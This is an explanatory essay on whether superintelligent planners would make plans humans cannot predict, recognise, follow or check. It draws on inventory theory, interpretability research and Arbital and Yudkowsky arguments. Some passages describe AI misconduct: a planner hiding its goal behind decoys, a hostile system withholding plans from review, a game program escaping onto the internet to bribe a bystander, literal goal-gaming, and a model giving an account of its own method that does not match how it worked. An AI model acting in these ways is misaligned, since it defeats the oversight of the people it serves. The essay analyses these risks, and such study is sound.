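# Would superintelligent planners produce plans humans cannot understand?

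## What it would mean for a plan to be beyond understanding

A superintelligent planner is a hypothetical AI system that chooses courses of action far better than the best humans do, across most kinds of task. Its plans might resemble what experts already recommend, carried out with fewer mistakes. They might also be plans that no person would have thought of, or that no person could make sense of even with help. Relevant research comes from operations research (the mathematics of running factories, warehouses and supply chains), computer chess, robotics and the study of neural networks. Whether humans could understand such plans is hard to settle, partly because "understanding a plan" covers several different abilities.

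Suppose a company makes water pumps in one factory, stores them in several warehouses, and asks a superintelligent planner to run the whole operation so that it fills customers' orders at the lowest cost. A textbook plan would use long production runs. If resetting the machines for a new model costs 2,000 dollars, that adds 20 dollars to the cost of each pump in a run of 100, but only 2 dollars in a run of 1,000. Economists call this fall in unit cost economies of scale. The plan would also include a buffer stock, meaning pumps kept beyond expected sales in case a supplier is late or orders jump. Choosing how much to keep involves a trade-off that Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, place at the centre of their field. Too much stock ties up money and may spoil, while too little loses sales and the customers'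 goodwill.

On the rival expectation, the managers would receive a plan they could not make sense of at all. It might call for a run of 37 pumps on a Tuesday, a large order of a part that is already plentiful, and a lease on a shed in a town where the company has no customers. Costs would fall, and nobody could explain why. This example is a little misleading, since a person made it up. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a Situational Awareness essay forecasting rapid AI progress, says superintelligent systems would be capable of "complicated behavior we couldn't even begin to understand".

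### Four tests of understanding

The pump company's managers could ask four questions about the plan, and the answers need not agree.

- Predicting: could they have foreseen the plan before they saw it?
- Recognising: with the plan in front of them and no commentary, could they see that it would work?
- Following: given a full and honest explanation, could they grasp why it works?
- Checking: could they confirm that it works, whether or not they grasp why?

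From here on, a plan is opaque if a competent person cannot understand why it works, even with a full and honest explanation. This is a much stronger condition than being surprising.

An example in *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) shows the difference between recognising a plan as sensible and following an explanation of it. A robot crossing a room avoids an open, straight route to its goal because its arm sticks out and might hit the wall. An onlooker who doesn't know this would not have predicted the detour and would take it for a mistake. One sentence about the arm is enough for the onlooker to follow the plan. *Explicability?* also describes plans that an onlooker would accept but could not predict. If several routes are equally short, any of them looks sensible, but the onlooker cannot tell which one the robot will take.

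Researchers who work on planning have their own terms for some of this. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, call behaviour *predictable* if an observer can anticipate how it will continue, *explicable* if it conforms to what the observer expects, and *legible* if it reveals the goal. They also offer a way to measure how lost an observer is. The observer holds several models of what the robot might be up to, plus a catch-all model, M₀, that stands for "something else entirely" and gives every behaviour the same small likelihood. As the robot moves, the observer updates the probability of each model. Explicability is then proportional to the probability left on everything except the catch-all:

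explicability of a behaviour ∝ the sum of P(M | behaviour) over all models M other than M₀

The plan is inexplicable to the managers in this sense if, after reading it, they put most of their probability on M₀. This measure is close to the test of recognising, but the two can differ, because a manager may find a plan to be exactly what they would expect from a cost-cutting machine and still doubt that it would cut costs.

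A person can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. The article *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would steer the game towards a win.

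The article illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. A spectator assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The spectator then has the same expectations about either player's next move, but very different expectations about who will win. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, he suspects that he has missed a strong idea, but if RandomBlue makes one, he suspects a blunder. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of their outcome. The managers of the pump company, for example, might confidently expect costs to fall but have no idea what the next delivery lorry will contain.

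Greater intelligence adds nothing in a game as small as tic-tac-toe, because people already know the best play. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, contrasts such games with "rich" problems, where more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. It reserves the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for agents that use facts people lack, so that people might not recognise a solution even if they were shown it in advance. The two expectations differ in large part over how much of running a factory is rich in this sense and how much is closer to tic-tac-toe.

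To check the plan, the company could run it in one warehouse for a season and compare the costs with those of the other warehouses. It could then tell whether the plan had worked there, over that season, by the measures it had thought to record, even if it didn't know why.

### Strategy, moves and inner computation

Someone who says a plan makes no sense may mean the overall strategy ("produce in bulk and keep a reserve"), a detailed move ("order 80 motors for the northern warehouse on Monday"), or the computation the machine used to arrive at 80. A person can understand any one of these without understanding the others.

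A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation the planner may meet. Unlike an ordinary plan, which lists steps, it also covers what to do if the lorry breaks down. In the warehouse systems that Maggiar and colleagues study, the policy takes in the current situation (past sales, costs, prices and the stock on the shelves) and returns the number of units to buy. This policy is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on numerical settings learned in training.

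Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. For a system that orders stock for a warehouse, the reward might be sales income minus the costs of buying and storing. The system tries a way of ordering, receives a score, adjusts its settings a little, and repeats this many times. Self-play is a variant in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. It suits games such as chess and Go because the opponent gets stronger along with the learner. In either form, nobody has to write the strategy down, so there may be no document explaining why the system does what it does.

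Even so, the strategy that comes out can be a plain one. *DeepStock* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system that decides how much stock to order at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. When engineers treat stock control as a generic decision problem and apply standard methods, the resulting orders are difficult to interpret. DeepStock builds in an old idea from inventory theory, the base-stock policy, which orders whatever brings stock back up to a fixed level. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the network no longer issues the order itself. It sets a target, and a simple rule does the rest:

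order = target − (stock on hand + stock already on its way), or zero if that is negative

Suppose a neural network sets a warehouse's target stock at 500 motors. With 320 on the shelf and 100 in transit, the order is 80. A clerk can follow the strategy, which is to top up to the target, and can calculate the order by hand. But the clerk can't see the network's inner settings that made the target 500 this week rather than 450.

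In DeepStock, people built in the familiar structure. Maggiar and colleagues at Amazon trained networks without any such structure and then examined what the networks had learned. The learned policies had many of the properties that theorists had already derived for optimal ordering, such as buying less when more is already in stock. An observer can find such regularities by comparing the orders placed in different situations, without reading the network. This is good evidence that an unreadable network can produce a strategy people recognise. But the evidence comes from classic stock problems whose good solutions theorists had at least partly worked out, so it doesn't show what a stronger planner would do with a whole company.

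Simple arithmetic is an even clearer example of an odd process producing a plain result. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, and that it learned to do sums through a separate process.

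The school method is still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95. An explanation can justify a result without describing the process that produced it. A sound justification may be enough for a manager who wants to know whether the pump plan will work, but it may not be enough for someone who wants to know what the planner was aiming at.

An inner computation that looks alien at first may also become understandable with study. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* examines how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, works out which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It represents each number as a set of positions on circles, with one circle for each remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 17, for example, sits at 1, 2, 7 and 17 on those circles. The model adds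 on each circle separately, and the results together identify 14. When the researchers altered the positions on the circles, the model's answer changed to a different month, which suggests that the model uses these circles to calculate. However, the researchers had to push the positions far beyond their natural range, and they call their account incomplete.

Mathematicians call the underlying technique Fourier decomposition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses a similar solution in small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where addition becomes rotation around a circle. So these computations were strange, but people could eventually understand them. They were also very small. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that working through a prompt of a few tens of words can take a person several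 hours.

Conversely, people can understand how a planner works without being able to predict what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations because they had designed the search, but they could not predict its moves.

### Length, missing background and concealment

Some plans are hard to understand mainly because they are long rather than opaque. A ten-thousand-page production schedule may contain only ordinary instructions. No manager will read it all, but a large enough staff could, and each of them would understand their part.

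A plan's length is harder to dismiss as an obstacle to understanding when no shorter explanation exists. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out its calculations on paper. In principle, a person with enough paper and time could, and every step would be simple. But they might not understand *why* a move was good if the only explanation was the entire calculation. At some length, a plan with no shorter explanation becomes too long to understand, and people who disagree about superintelligent plans may disagree about where that point is.

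The onlooker in the case of the robot's arm was puzzled because they were missing background. In what planning researchers call *model reconciliation*, the robot supplies facts on which its model of the task differs from the person's, until the person agrees that the plan was the best one available. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still lists such mismatches among the reasons people find robots hard to understand. The missing background can range from one fact about an arm to an undiscovered science, as in Arbital's example of an eleventh-century reader given the blueprint of an air conditioner. A plan that depends on new science fails the test of recognising. Whether it also fails the test of following depends on whether someone could teach the science.

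Concealment is a different problem, because a hidden plan may be very simple. Chakraborti and colleagues survey ways a planner can keep an observer guessing about its goal or next steps, or make a decoy goal look more likely than the real one. In the strictest version, the planner's visible behaviour is identical whichever of several goals it is pursuing, so even an adversary who reruns the planner cannot tell which one it is. If the pump company's planner were quietly building up stock for a purpose of its own, any storeman could follow the plan once told about it. The definition of an opaque plan therefore specifies an honest explanation. In practice, a manager given a baffling instruction may be unable to tell whether the reasons are beyond him or the planner has withheld them.

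### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

If people can recognise, follow or at least check a superintelligent planner's proposals, they can review them before acting and reject the dangerous ones. Otherwise, they have to decide whether to trust the planner itself. Arbital describes a version of this problem for agents that build other agents, where whoever approves a smarter successor's design must do so without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

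A hostile system would not submit its plans for review, so people would have to predict them. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, a short explainer, warns that people could expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to achieve them, yet be unable to predict its specific actions. Some predictions would still be possible. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board but knows that it will not knock the board over, because the program has no arm. A system that runs factories, places orders and signs leases has many more ways to act, and its opponents would have to work out which of them it could use. They could lose to a plan they would have understood if someone had explained it in time.

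## Why good plans might repeat familiar advice

Someone who expects a superintelligent planner to give the pump company a textbook plan could argue in four steps.

1. Running a factory involves the same difficulties whoever does it. Materials, space and time are scarce, nobody knows next month's orders exactly, and resetting a machine costs the same whether ten pumps follow or a thousand.
2. These difficulties determine which policy is best.
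3. Any planner that optimises well enough will arrive at that policy, or at one that does almost as well.
4. People have already worked out what the best policy looks like and have written it down.

Without the last step, the argument would only show that good planners agree with one another, possibly on a plan no human has thought of.

An early and very general version of the argument was about aliens. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought people could converse with intelligent beings from another planet because every problem-solver has to cope with limited space, time and materials. Managing space and materials well requires some notion of a thing, and managing time well requires some notion of a goal. He added that certain ideas have no simple alternatives, so any search that tries simple ideas first will find them.

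Minsky's evidence came from an experiment with Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that each follow a short set of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand, starting with the simplest. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one longer, which amounts to counting. Minsky concluded that any other way of counting is so much more complicated that a growing mind would find the ordinary one first. He thought ideas such as utility might be nearly as universal, which would let people and aliens at least arrange to trade.

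Minsky called these arguments "very weak". He allowed that they might apply only to the earlier stages of a mind's development, while it is still concerned with survival and with controlling the physical world. He also thought they must fail somewhere for complicated things, which can come in many versions. Running a pump factory does involve controlling the physical world, but scheduling a year's work across several warehouses is more complicated than counting pumps, and a planner that keeps searching long after it has found the simple ideas may find other ones. Stock control is a better test than arithmetic because in some cases people can calculate the best plan exactly and examine it.

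### Why a planner would keep spare stock

Suppose one of the company's sites decides each Monday how many motors to have in stock for the week. Its demand forecast is a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so demand should fall between 80 and 120 in about two weeks out of three. Each motor the site is short costs it 9 dollars in lost profit and goodwill, and each motor left over costs it 1 dollar.

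To find the right stock, ask whether one more motor is worth having. Let F(S) be the probability that demand turns out to be S or less. If the site already has S motors, an extra one will sit unused with probability F(S), which costs 1 dollar, and will prevent a shortage with probability 1 − F(S), which is worth 9 dollars. Adding motors pays until the two expected amounts are equal:

9 × (1 − F(S)) = 1 × F(S), so F(S) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

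The site should therefore stock enough to cover demand in nine weeks out of ten. On a bell curve, that point lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean:

S = 100 + 1.28 × 20 ≈ 126

The buffer is about 26 motors. With it, shortages and leftovers cost the site about 35 dollars a week on average, compared with about 80 dollars if the site stocked exactly the 100 motors it expects to need.

A clerk and a superintelligence with the same forecast and the same costs would both choose 126. The familiar advice is wrong when a spare motor costs at least as much as a missing one. If the two costs were equal, the ratio would be 0.5 and the best buffer would be zero. If a spare cost more, the site should stock less than it expects to sell.

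In *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), Arrow, Harris and Marschak derived a more general condition that also allows for bulk discounts and a lump-sum penalty for running out. Without those, it reduces to the ratio above. They pointed out that choosing a stock level always involves a judgement about how bad a shortage would be, even if nobody states it. So a manager can work backwards from the planner's stock level to its assumptions. If it stocks 147 motors, either it treats a missing motor as about 99 times as costly as a spare one, or it expects demand to vary more than the manager expects.

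Now suppose the company has four such sites. If each keeps its own buffer, the buffers total about 103 motors. If one central warehouse serves all four, and their demands are independent, the company needs only half as many. A busy week at one site will often coincide with a quiet week at another, so the standard deviation of total demand is 40 (20 times the square root of four) rather than 80, and the pooled buffer is 1.28 × 40, or about 51. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023), in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, describe the same arrangement in retail. Shelf space in shops is scarce and expensive, so most stock goes to a central warehouse, where storage is cheaper and the combined demand is easier to forecast.

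Pooling would explain why the baffling plan that the pump company's managers received included the lease on a shed in a town with no customers. The town may be central to the four sites. But the saving depends on demand at each site varying independently. If a wet spring raises demand everywhere at once, the standard deviation of the total goes back towards 80 and pooling saves very little.

### Why a planner would buy and produce in bulk

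The standard derivation of economies of scale in ordering assumes that demand is steady and known. The company uses D motors a year. Each order costs K dollars to place, whatever its size, and keeping one motor in stock for a year costs h dollars. If the company orders Q motors at a time, it places D/Q orders a year and has Q/2 motors in stock on average. Apart from the price of the motors, it pays

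yearly cost = K × D/Q + h × Q/2

Larger orders reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best order size and the lowest possible cost per motor:

Q = √(2KD/h)

cost per motor = √(2Kh/D)

With K at 50 dollars, h at 4 dollars and a yearly demand of 1,000, the company should order about 158 motors at a time. Ordering and storage then cost about 0.63 dollars per motor. If demand quadruples to 4,000, the best order size is about 316 and the cost per motor halves to about 0.32 dollars. A cleverer planner could not improve on either cost without changing K, h or D. The same formula gives a rough length for a production run if K is the cost of resetting the machines.

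Practical people had found this answer before the theorists did. Arrow and colleagues credited it essentially to R. H. Wilson, formerly of the Bell Telephone Company, and to other writers. They added a proof that it is best to let stock run down to zero and then order the same amount every time, which people had usually accepted on intuition. That history favours the convergence argument, since people who were not especially good optimisers still found the answer.

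It helped that many order sizes cost almost the same. A manager who orders 237 motors instead of 158, half as many again, raises the yearly cost by only about 8 per cent, so superhuman precision is worth little here. But this also makes the plan harder to predict. The planner may choose among these order sizes for a minor reason, such as the capacity of a lorry or a supplier's holiday, and a manager who knows the formula would then still guess the wrong number.

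### What the theorems prove

Both calculations leave out an important feature of real warehouses. The first carries nothing over from one week to the next, and the second uses constant demand, although real demand is uncertain.

Arrow and colleagues took on this harder problem with a rule that uses two numbers, s and S. When stock falls to s or lower, the company orders enough to bring it up to S. Otherwise it orders nothing. They showed how to choose the best s and S from the spread of demand, the cost of placing an order and the penalty for running out. But they assumed the rule had this form and did not prove that no other kind of rule could do better, so in 1951 the second step of the convergence argument still had a gap.

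Herbert Scarf, an American economist, supplied the missing proof in 1960. *Stochastic Inventory Control*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the proof, starting with the easier case in which placing an order carries no fixed charge. In that case, a plot of the last week's expected cost against the amount of stock after ordering is shaped like a bowl, because too little stock leaves customers waiting and too much is expensive to keep. The best stock level is at the bottom of the bowl. A manager with less than that should order up to it, and one with more should order nothing.

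The cost for the week before is that week's own bowl plus an average of the costs that may follow. Sums and averages of bowls are also bowls, so the same conclusion holds for that week, and the argument repeats for each earlier week back to the present. The base-stock policy, which tops stock up to a target, is therefore the best rule every week, although the target may change.

A fixed charge K for each order complicates this, because the curve may now have several dips. Scarf showed that these dips don't justify an order once stock is above a certain level s, because no higher level is cheaper by more than K. The best rule is to wait until stock falls below s and then order enough to raise it to a higher level S. If s is 150 and S is 500, a warehouse with 180 motors should order nothing, and one with 140 should order 360.

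Within its assumptions this result is absolute, and no planner, however intelligent, can beat the best rule of this kind. The assumptions in the lecture notes are quite strict:

- The company stocks one product, which arrives as soon as it orders.
- Each week's demand is independent of the last, and the planner knows the probabilities.
- Customers who find the shelf empty wait for the next delivery.
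- The price per unit is constant, apart from the fixed charge for each order.
- Storage and shortage costs are convex, meaning that each further unit of surplus or shortage costs at least as much as the one before.

Later researchers found that some of these conditions matter less than others. *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* extends the result to a business with no planned end date, and reaches similar conclusions when deliveries take time. Scarf (2000), in *Optimal Inventory Policies When Sales Are Discretionary*, found that the rule remains best if the manager can choose to meet only part of the demand. According to *(S,s) policy is an optimal trading strategy*, the two-number rule is also the best way for a trader to buy and store a commodity, with a target that depends on the market price.

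Arrow and colleagues had expected discounts on large purchases to change the rule. Porteus (1970), in *On the Optimality of Generalized (s,S) Policies*, showed that when larger orders get progressively cheaper per unit, the best policy is a generalised version of Scarf's rule, in which how far to top up can depend on how low the stock has fallen. The result still holds when costs and the spread of demand vary over time, but Porteus had to assume that demand follows a particular family of distributions.

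These results support the idea that the problem itself determines the form of the best plan, at least for a single product. But each extension needed its own proof and often a new condition. According to the lecture notes, small changes in the assumptions can dramatically affect the properties these proofs rely on.

### When the best rule is not simple

One such change is to let customers leave when an item is out of stock. Scarf's proof assumes that they wait, but Alvo and colleagues cite a finding that only 9 to 22 per cent of shoppers are willing to postpone a purchase in that situation.

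If customers wait for out-of-stock items, the manager can add up the stock on the shelf and on its way, subtract what customers are owed, and base the next order on that one number. Every unit of demand reduces the total by one, whether or not the shelf is empty. If customers leave instead, that number is no longer enough. Suppose a site has 20 motors on the shelf and 100 in transit. If the 100 arrive tomorrow, the site will probably sell them. If they arrive in three weeks, many customers will find an empty shelf and go elsewhere, and their demand will never reduce the total. The best order then depends on the size and arrival date of every shipment, so with a twelve-week delivery time the manager has to track about a dozen numbers instead of one.

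*Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models* (2012) describes the best policy for this problem as unknown in general and "poorly understood". The fourth step of the convergence argument fails here because nobody has written down a best policy for the planner to repeat.

Having two suppliers can cause the same trouble. If they differ only in price, with one charging less per order and the other less per motor, Porteus's rule may still apply. The problem is harder if they differ in speed. If a nearby firm delivers in a week at a high price and an overseas firm takes three months at a low one, how much to buy nearby depends on when each overseas shipment will arrive, and in general no single target can account for those dates. Companies can still use a simple rule, such as ordering the same quantity from overseas every week and topping up from the nearby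 firm.

Simple rules also do surprisingly well when a shortage makes customers leave. If losing a sale is very expensive, the old base-stock policy comes close to the lowest possible cost, because a company that can't afford shortages will carry so much stock that it rarely loses a customer. If deliveries take a very long time, the even simpler rule of ordering the same amount every week, regardless of what is on the shelf, also comes close. Today's stock is a poor guide to stock six months from now, so ignoring it adds little cost.

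Most of these results are *asymptotic*, meaning the gap between the simple rule and the best one shrinks to zero as the delay or the cost of a lost sale grows without limit. They may not help a company whose deliveries take three weeks. According to *Optimality gap of constant-order policies decays exponentially in the lead time* (2014), early guarantees for the constant order were of little practical use because they required enormous delays. The paper proves that the gap closes exponentially fast as the delay grows. A company can also choose the wrong simple rule. Alvo and colleagues note that a base-stock policy may perform poorly when customers leave and deliveries are slow.

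Maggiar and colleagues list several attempts to find a rule that works in more of these situations. One combines the two ideas by ordering up to a target but never ordering more than a fixed maximum. *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (2021) describes another, which estimates how much stock will be left when today's order arrives and orders enough to raise that estimate to a fixed level. This rule has only one number to set, and its cost approaches the best possible both when delays are long and when lost sales are expensive.

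All this is good evidence that a company can do well with a plan a clerk could carry out, but weaker evidence that a superintelligent planner would choose one. A planner with computing power to spare could work out the complicated policy and save the last fraction of a per cent in cost. Neural networks trained by Alvo and colleagues came within 0.35 per cent of the best cost on average in each of four test problems without using a simple rule.

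A simple rule may also be an unfamiliar one. Researchers regarded the problem of lost sales and slow deliveries as generally intractable for over fifty years, and it came as a surprise when one of them proved in 2004 that a constant order can sometimes beat the more sophisticated base-stock policy. Before then, a manager who saw the planner order more of a part that was already plentiful might well have called in a technician. He would have failed to recognise a good plan, though he could have followed the explanation in a minute or two. (The baffling plan for the pump company included just such an order.)

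### Better forecasts and cheaper changeovers

The first step of the convergence argument, that uncertainty is part of the task, is only partly right, because the uncertainty about next week's demand, for example, depends on who is forecasting it.

Suppose the planner forecasts so well that the standard deviation of demand at one site falls from 20 motors to 5. The costs are still 9 dollars and 1 dollar, so the best stock is still 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, but the buffer falls from about 26 motors to about 6. Some people who expect AI to run whole industries think it would come close to perfect just-in-time production, in which every part arrives as the next machine needs it and almost nothing waits in a warehouse. The formula gives the same result in the limit, since a planner with perfect forecasts and reliable deliveries would need no buffer.

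Nobody knows how far forecasting errors can fall. If a customer needs a pump because a pipe burst in the night, no analysis of last year's sales could have predicted the order a month earlier. Some uncertainty would remain, so the planner would still have some reason to keep a buffer. It could also reduce that uncertainty by means other than forecasting, such as paying customers to order early or moving production closer to them.

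Fixed costs can change as well. In the earlier example, placing an order cost 50 dollars and the best order size was 158. If the planner redesigns the machines so that a changeover between production runs costs only 2.70 dollars, the same formula gives a best run of 37 pumps, the length that looked arbitrary to the managers. The textbook advice to use long production runs is now bad, even though the formula is still correct.

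Small runs and thin buffers are familiar too, since manufacturers developed just-in-time production long before anyone expected a machine to plan it. But using this to defend the convergence argument weakens it, because if a full warehouse and an empty one both count as textbook plans, the argument rules out very little about what the factory will look like. It still implies that the managers could follow the reasons for either plan once they knew the costs and the quality of the forecast.

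People might not be able to follow the forecast. Cutting the standard deviation from 20 to 5 reduces the site's expected weekly losses from about $35 to about $9, while the stocking rule is already optimal and can't be improved. A planner that is much better than people at this job would therefore probably get most of its advantage from forecasting. A manager would then be in much the same position as the clerk who could top up to a neural network's target without seeing where it came from.

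### How large the firm would grow

In the order-size formula, the cost per unit keeps falling however much volume grows, but real firms stop growing. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributes this to coordination costs, which rise faster than the number of employees. Staff and managers want different things, so the firm has to monitor them and settle their disputes, and it can't rely on them to share what they know. Past a certain size, these costs cancel out the economies of scale.

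Dai argues that most of these costs would disappear in a company run by copies of one AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with the broad abilities of a person). The copies would share the same aims, so each could ask another for information and trust the answer. Such a company could grow far larger than any today. Considering efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy.

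Part of the gain would come from prices. Suppose a motor costs 40 dollars to make, and its only manufacturer sells it to the pump company for 60. The pump company spends another 60 dollars on each pump, so it turns away a customer who offers 110. If the two firms merged, they would accept the offer, because the pump costs them only 100 dollars to make in total. Firms already merge for this reason, but each merger adds coordination costs.

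In a comment on the post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that conflicting aims are only part of the problem, because communication also takes effort and different parts of an organisation are good at different things. He had worked in large companies without feeling at odds with their goals, but their plans were so large and complex that he couldn't easily understand them. He suggested that this might be the most efficient way to work even with perfectly loyal staff, because explaining the whole plan to everyone would take too much effort. Later in the exchange, Shah came to think that conflicting aims were the larger problem. But his experience shows that people already carry out plans that no single employee sees in full, and many of those plans are presumably ordinary in every detail.

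Dai also had doubts. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's remark that people who agree completely on values can still coordinate badly, but he could not find out what other obstacles Hanson had in mind. He also noted that many intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, which he took as a warning about predicting the future from theory.

If Dai is right, the planner could use a principle from the first chapter of an economics textbook to build a company unlike any that has existed. An economist who knew the principle might not foresee the company, because past experience would suggest that firms stop growing at a certain size. But the reason for its size would be easy to explain.

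### When the planner changes the task

The theorems apply to a planner with very few choices. Arrow and colleagues said that their policymaker could decide only how much to order and when. They left out pricing, advertising, and bargaining with customers or competitors. This simplification was sensible for a stockroom in 1951, but a superintelligent planner running a whole company would have all of these options and many others.

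Extra options can't make the best available plan worse, since the planner can ignore them, but they can change it completely. Suppose many customers buy pumps because the same valley floods every spring. The planner might find that the company would earn more by building a drainage channel and charging the valley's farmers a yearly fee. Demand for pumps there would collapse, and so would the need for a buffer or a production run. Scarf's theorem would still be true, but it would no longer apply to the company's business.

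The plan depends partly on the planner's instructions. The pump company asked for the lowest cost of filling customers' orders. Taken literally, that instruction might favour driving away most of the customers, since a company with fewer orders spends less on filling them. A manager could easily understand this plan, and would presumably want to stop it.

The convergence argument is therefore strongest when someone else has fixed the product, the costs and the available actions, as with a system that only decides how many motors to reorder. It weakens as the planner gains control over more of these. Even a plan that replaces the task may be easy to follow, as the drainage channel is, unless it depends on facts that people don't know.

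## Why better planners might find plans we cannot follow

The best-known argument that superintelligent planners would use facts people don't know comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. He set out much of the argument in entries for the website Arbital. He begins with a modest claim about predicting chess moves and ends with a machine that people couldn't recognise as a solution even if they saw a drawing of it.

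### From a surprising move to an unreadable drawing

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that anyone who could foresee all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this into a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

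The proof only rules out predicting every decision correctly. If the pump company's managers foresaw 999 of the planner's next 1,000 orders, the proof would still hold, and the order they missed might be for 237 motors instead of 158, which hardly affects the cost. The proof also doesn't cover a manager who has a second copy of the planner. He could run the copy and read off the real planner's order without becoming any cleverer himself. So this step concerns only the test of predicting, and it doesn't show how badly the managers will guess.

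Vingean uncertainty differs from ordinary ignorance in how a person should react to a surprise. A strange move by Deep Blue suggests a strong idea, because Deep Blue must have rated it above every other move. By the same logic, a manager should become more hopeful when the planner orders something absurd. This is sound if the planner is in fact better than he is and is trying to cut costs, but if the planner is broken or dishonest, the same reasoning will lead him to approve any order.

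Strange behavior alone is poor evidence of superior intelligence. According to Arbital, a program can be less competent than a person and still be unpredictable because it searches options that people have trouble handling. Most stories about AI systems doing something unexpected could fit this description.

The room for surprise also depends on how rich the problem is, meaning how much the solution would improve with more computing power. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich because people have already explored all of it. A twelve-digit combination lock isn't rich either, because a wrong combination gives no clue to whether it is close, so even a genius would have to try them one at a time. Arbital compares problems like the lock to an inaccessible peak surrounded by flat ground. Stock control is rich only in some cases, such as when deliveries are slow and customers won't wait.

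A genius might open the lock with a drill. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a tic-tac-toe program. If the program could switch its transistors to act as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent, it would be playing in the real world, where nobody knows the best move.

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't consider all the options it is choosing from. This is still a failure of prediction, but a worse one than the chess spectator's. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, the spectator can give each a 5 per cent chance and be certain it will play one of them. The managers have no such list for a planner that runs a whole company. If they hadn't thought of draining the flooded valley, they would have given that plan no probability, although they might have seen its merits as soon as they read it.

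With *strong* cognitive uncontainability, humans also wouldn't see the plan's merits. In Arbital's air-conditioner example, an eleventh-century reader wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to bring in cold water from a river and run it over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. The machine lets a liquid evaporate at low pressure indoors, which draws heat out of the room, and then compresses the vapour so that it condenses outdoors and releases the heat. Without knowing that pressure changes a liquid's boiling point, he couldn't see why the machine should blow cold air, however long he studied the sketch.

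The reader fails the test of recognising, but Yudkowsky stipulates that nobody explains the machine or switches it on. With a teacher and a few demonstrations, the reader could probably follow how it works, and with a working machine he could check it by holding his hand in front of it. An air conditioner is therefore not an opaque plan, since an honest explanation would be enough for him to understand it.

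Whether people today are in the same position depends on how much they have left to discover. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's arguments on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and people have been surprised before by the ways others found to exploit it. People in the tenth century could not have predicted the limits of twentieth-century technology, even though humans invented it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. On the other hand, people know some subjects very well. Chemists can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The apparent absence of visiting aliens is also weak evidence that physics does not allow travel faster than light, because their absence would be even harder to explain if it did.

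A pump factory involves both kinds of subject. The metal and the lorries behave in well-known ways, but the customers, suppliers and staff are people.

A planner may be predictable in outline even if it has options that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, expected competing superintelligences to obey economic rationality in some respects. He also thought that a fairly small number of guesses about their values might be enough to predict the general shape of the world they would make. Yudkowsky, too, thinks people can know something about smarter minds. In *Vingean uncertainty*, he imagines finding a giant alien machine. An engineer could recognise that its pipes are metal so that they hold their shape, and that its superconducting cables are an efficient way to carry power, without knowing what the power is for. In the same way, a manager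 might recognise the warehouse, the lorries and the spare motors in a plan without understanding its purpose.

### Whether people could check a plan before using it

An air conditioner is easy to check because switching it on does no harm. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, deals with plans that nobody can safely try out first. He believes someone would have to use an AI to perform a "pivotal act", roughly an action big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He claims that humans could not check in advance any AI output powerful enough to do this.

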